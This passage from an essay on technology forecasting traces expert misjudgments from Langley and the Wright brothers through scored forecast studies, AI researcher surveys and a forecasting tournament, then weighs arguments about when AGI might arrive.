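A reader who knew nothing of gliders could still have found a hopeful opinion in Scientific American's *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*. The article also quotes Langley, who said that the machinery had given "every reason to anticipate a successful flight" and that his team's belief in eventual success was "in no way affected" by the accident. Langley had more experience with large powered models than anyone alive, but he was wrong about his own machine, which broke up on 8 December.

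Langley's optimism had begun in the laboratory. In 1891 he announced that one horsepower could carry a little over 200 pounds at about 40 miles an hour. That figure was for a bare flat surface, and the powered models that Chanute reviewed carried only 30 to 55 pounds per horsepower. Langley's forecast failed, but this is easy to forget because the Wrights flew nine days after his last trial, which made his general hope for flight seem justified.

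### What the Wrights had by October 1903

The Wrights thought Langley and Maxim were wrong to put "delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage". They wanted to learn to manage the wings first. When their 1901 glider lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure predicted, they stopped trusting the tables, built two testing machines, and measured nearly fifty wing surfaces at angles from zero to 45 degrees.

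The Wright brothers' 1902 glider confirmed their figures. It covered more than 600 feet on its best glides and stayed under control in winds of up to 36 miles an hour. The pilot balanced it by moving a rudder while twisting the wings so that the left and right sides met the air at different angles. The brothers applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before they flew with an engine.

The Wrights had planned a 600-pound machine with eight horsepower. The engine was stronger than expected, which let them add 150 pounds, partly to strengthen the wings. They found that marine engineers had no usable theory of the propeller, so they spent months working one out. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

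Two years after Wilbur said flight was fifty years away, the brothers had most of what they needed. This was peak knowledge in Yudkowsky's sense, though Chanute had made part of it public. A popular story says that Orville's diary for 9 October, the day of the editorial, reads "We started assembly today", but that wording is unconfirmed. A week later Wilbur still did not sound certain when he wrote to Chanute that Langley had had his fling and failed, that it now seemed to be the brothers' turn to throw, and that he wondered what their luck would be.

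### Disbelief after the flights

For years after 17 December, many people still doubted that the Wrights had flown. The fullest collection of examples is *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, a Harper's Magazine article by the Wrights' authorized biographer, Fred Kelly. An online reprint dates it to August 1955, but Kelly must have written it earlier, because he reports a recent conversation with Orville, who died in January 1948. Kelly sides with the brothers, but he admits that as a young reporter near their home in Dayton, Ohio, he dismissed the story without checking it.

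The Associated Press's man in Dayton turned down the news of the first flights. In the spring of 1904 the Wrights invited reporters to a pasture outside the city, where the engine ran badly and the machine went only about sixty feet. Two or three reporters had not wanted to come, and none came back after the next day. "We just didn't believe it," a Dayton city editor told Kelly later. Others did not know the difference between an airplane and a balloon with a motor. When Orville told another editor that he and Wilbur often stayed in the air for five minutes, the editor thought this too ordinary to print.

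People with more technical knowledge did little better. A. I. Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, watched the Wrights fly their first full circle in September 1904 and offered his account to Scientific American, which did not publish it. Scientific American had been hopeful about Langley in 1903, but in December 1905 it reported that only balloons had flown successfully that year, although the Wrights had flown 24 miles ten weeks earlier. Around the same time, the War Department told the Wrights that it would take no action until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally "and to carry an operator".

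Some of this doubt was reasonable. The War Department often heard from inventors of flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and the Wrights were keeping their design secret. In January 1904 L'Aérophile praised their report but noted that it did not give the difference in height between the starting and landing points. That difference mattered because a machine can glide downhill without an engine.

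Ferber accepted the flights within weeks, though he thought them "not as wonderful as they say" and was glad to have six months to catch up. Most members of the French Aero Club were still unconvinced in December 1905, after a visitor to Dayton had interviewed eyewitnesses and sent them a detailed report. According to Kelly, many did not want to believe it, because they hoped a Frenchman would be the first to fly.

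The Times's view matched that of the experts, if the word includes great scientists who had never worked on flight. Newcomb, Kelvin and Melville had made their names in astronomy, physics and naval engineering. Whether a person had followed the gliding experiments predicts what he believed better than whether he was a scientist. Newcomb's essay discusses Langley and Maxim but mentions no gliders, while Chanute and Ferber, who had both built gliders, were quick to accept the news. Kelly thinks that Newcomb's arguments reached the public through editors who had read them. If so, some of the journalists' disbelief came from experts.

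But people who knew the latest results could still forecast badly. Langley knew a great deal and was too hopeful, while Wilbur knew more than almost anyone in 1901 and was too gloomy. Knowing the results mainly kept people from accepting arguments that experiments had already refuted. The gliding experiments were public, unlike Fermi's reactor, so Newcomb could have read about Lilienthal's landings. He could not have learned from them that the Wrights would fly in December, but he would have found an answer to his question about how a flying machine could stop.

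## How well experts have forecast technology and AI

A selection effect distorts lists of famous wrong forecasts, because people remember and quote only the most embarrassing ones. They quote the Times editorial, Newcomb's essay and Wilbur Wright's remark because the airplane worked. In the same years, the War Department also heard from inventors of perpetual-motion machines. Anyone who dismissed those machines was right, but nobody collects such remarks.

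### What a famous miss can prove

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird objects that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord both rely on the same few stories about flight and nuclear energy. Aird argues that people who look for expert blunders would be almost as sure to find four good ones if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. Aird also thinks some of the stories are less clear-cut than they seem. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark annoyed Szilard so much that he set out to prove it wrong, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. This is a poor defense of Rutherford, because a forecast that provokes its own refutation is no more useful to a listener than any other wrong forecast.

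An invented example shows how much an expert's doubt is worth. Suppose experts consider 1,000 proposed inventions, of which 50 (5%) will work within five years and 950 will not. They are skeptical about 80% of the inventions that are close and 90% of those that are not. They therefore doubt 40 close ones and 855 distant ones, and the chance that an invention they doubt is close is

40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%.

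The experts' skepticism is weak evidence that the invention is far off, so a listener who saw a 5% chance that it was near should lower that to 4.5% rather than raise it.

A collector of foolish quotations would use the 40 mistakes and ignore the 855 correct doubts. If the experts were much better and doubted only 20% of the close inventions, they would still make 10 mistakes, which is plenty for a page of quotations, but an invention they doubted would then have only a 1.2% chance of being close. The page would look much the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to judge how far to trust experts.

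Selected cases can still be useful evidence when there are few cases to select from. If history contains about 100 inventions as important as the airplane and the atomic bomb, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such inventions were surprises. That rate is high enough to worry about when a technology is dangerous. Ord's conclusion is similarly modest. He thinks an eminent scientist's dismissal is a reason to doubt a technology, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it", and Aird agrees.

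### Reviews that scored whole sets of forecasts

Measuring how often experts are wrong requires scoring a whole set of forecasts, including the dull ones. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely.

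Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior U.S. Army scientists whether each technology now existed as a tested system. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. He attributed this to computing having become steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

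*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. An event had to happen within 30% of the predicted interval, so one forecast for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. By Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, and only 14% of longer ones. Scoring probably explains much of the gap between that 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%, because Kott and Perconti asked only whether the predicted technology existed by 2020 and gave partial credit. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

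They also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that experts are usually too pessimistic, but it is limited because these reviews mostly scored claims that something *would* happen. Kahn and Wiener's list contained only such claims, so every failure on it was overoptimistic. Hardly anyone has scored a large set of claims like Newcomb's, that something would *not* happen. Kott and Perconti mention one small exception, a 1981 exercise on mental health care with nine forecasts that a development would occur and nine that one would not. Thirteen of the 18 were right thirty years later.

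Reviews of this kind also tend to leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Funk (2017) looked for them in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. He counted eight big sellers that MIT's Technology Review had not chosen as "breakthrough technologies", and found that only four of those it had chosen had sales above $10 billion.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for better studies on behalf of Open Philanthropy and concluded that he could learn very little from the existing ones. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and reviewers seldom had a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Without such a rule, readers can't tell whether a score of 76% reflects skill or easy questions.

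### Early optimism about AI

Many founders of AI research made the opposite mistake from Newcomb's by expecting progress too soon. In an earlier review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced their best-known predictions to the original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest scientific problems would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 his guess for a similar machine was 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

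These forecasts are also subject to the selection effect, because the wildest versions get quoted most. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services.

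A 1972 survey is better evidence because its results include everyone who answered. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. No such computer existed in 1992 or in 2022, so nearly six in ten expected it too early. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier forecasts.

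### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance within 45 years. For others, who were asked about every occupation instead, the figure was 122 years. (Retellings often give 44 and 121.) Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should be little or no later than the first.

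The survey team asked both questions again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

| Survey year | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, which gave 2060. That survey also included some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign that these researchers anticipated the progress of the next few years.

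Nobody knows why the two columns differ so much. The occupation questions first made people think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then about a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Wording also matters. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

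The respondents also thought their own work would be unusually hard to automate. In 2016 they estimated that the automation of AI research was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than jobs in any other category.

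### A tournament with a score

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the developments behind them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions they were asked had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

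| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their errors on the four questions are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models produced all four results. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong.

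Both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

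Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

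### Forecasts about mathematics

The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by 2045. They gave it the same chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050.

The 27-year forecast was a median, and under the constant-chance model, an event with a median wait of 27 years has about a 7% chance of happening within three. One such surprise would be unremarkable, but a run of surprises in the same direction, like the Olympiad result and the three benchmarks, is harder to attribute to luck. More likely, forecasters underestimated how fast language models were improving.

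### The case against short timelines

Overoptimistic forecasts about AI have also continued, and critics who doubt that AGI will arrive soon emphasize them. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) gives three examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. Many people in the industry promised widespread driverless cars years ago.

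All three forecasts missed their dates, but later events have supported some more than others. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about the change but expected it too soon. Hinton had said that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI now helps radiologists but has not replaced them. In a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Cruise, one of the main driverless car companies, has shut down. Another, Waymo, had a real business by August 2025, with about 2,000 driverless taxis in American cities, but these did only a tiny part of all driving.

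Bouchard also argued from what AI could not do in October 2025. Language models had made no novel scientific discovery then, but they have since. They were also "terrible at agentic tasks", meaning work that takes many steps on a computer. Bouchard did not expect rapid improvement, because models have less recorded computer work to learn from than books and web pages. But the failures of models in October 2025 are weak evidence about what models can do a year later.

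Bouchard also doubted AI's economic value, citing two studies. One, by the evaluation group METR, found that an AI assistant made programmers 19% less productive. The other found mixed results among customer support workers. Both tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so their findings, too, may not apply to newer ones. Bouchard's definition of AGI also requires a machine to learn from as few examples as a person does, and results in mathematics do not show that machines can do this.

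Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that seven years is longer than it sounds. In 2018 the approach behind today's language models amounted to a paper or two, and by 2025 it had produced Olympiad-level mathematics. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress in seven years is not necessarily enough to reach AGI from a new idea. That is true, but like the Times's argument for a million years, it hardly supports such an extreme estimate. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%, with at least 95% confidence. If the remaining 5% allows even a one in ten chance, the total is 0.5%, five times Bouchard's ceiling.

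Another common reply to the Wright story is to ask what became of the flying car. This is fair, because it applies the same method to a different example. Anyone free to choose the technology, the period and the measure can draw almost any lesson from history. Some who make this point would rather reason from the science itself, as a physicist could have calculated the energy in uranium from the masses of atoms. But that calculation gives the size of the explosion but not when it would happen, and Newcomb's case shows that physical reasoning can go wrong too.

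Inventors had flown cars with wings by the 1940s, but the flying car failed because few people wanted to buy one. The Wrights' critics, by contrast, doubted that flight was possible at all. Because a technology can work without being widely adopted, Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The same distinction explains much of the disagreement about radiologists and drivers.

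### Which way the errors lean

Across technology as a whole, expert errors do not clearly tend toward pessimism. Fye and colleagues found no tendency in either direction, while Langley, the early AI researchers and the tournament's climate forecasters were too optimistic. Since about 2022, the direction of error in AI forecasts has depended on the question. Experts have mostly expected AI's abilities in mathematics and on tests to arrive later than they did, but have often expected it to replace people at work sooner than it has. The tendency to predict too late is recent and comes from one fast-moving field, so it would be rash to treat it as a general rule about experts.

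Forecasts of specific results have been steadier than forecasts of AGI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 of them moved later. Over the same year, the expected date for all tasks moved by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. Steadier forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, but when a specific forecast fails, everyone can see it and adjust. Forecasts of AGI can't be corrected this way until very late, and a change of wording can move them by decades.

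The tournament's first question about AGI will be resolved in 2030 based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Their record so far gives little reason to prefer either forecast, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks.
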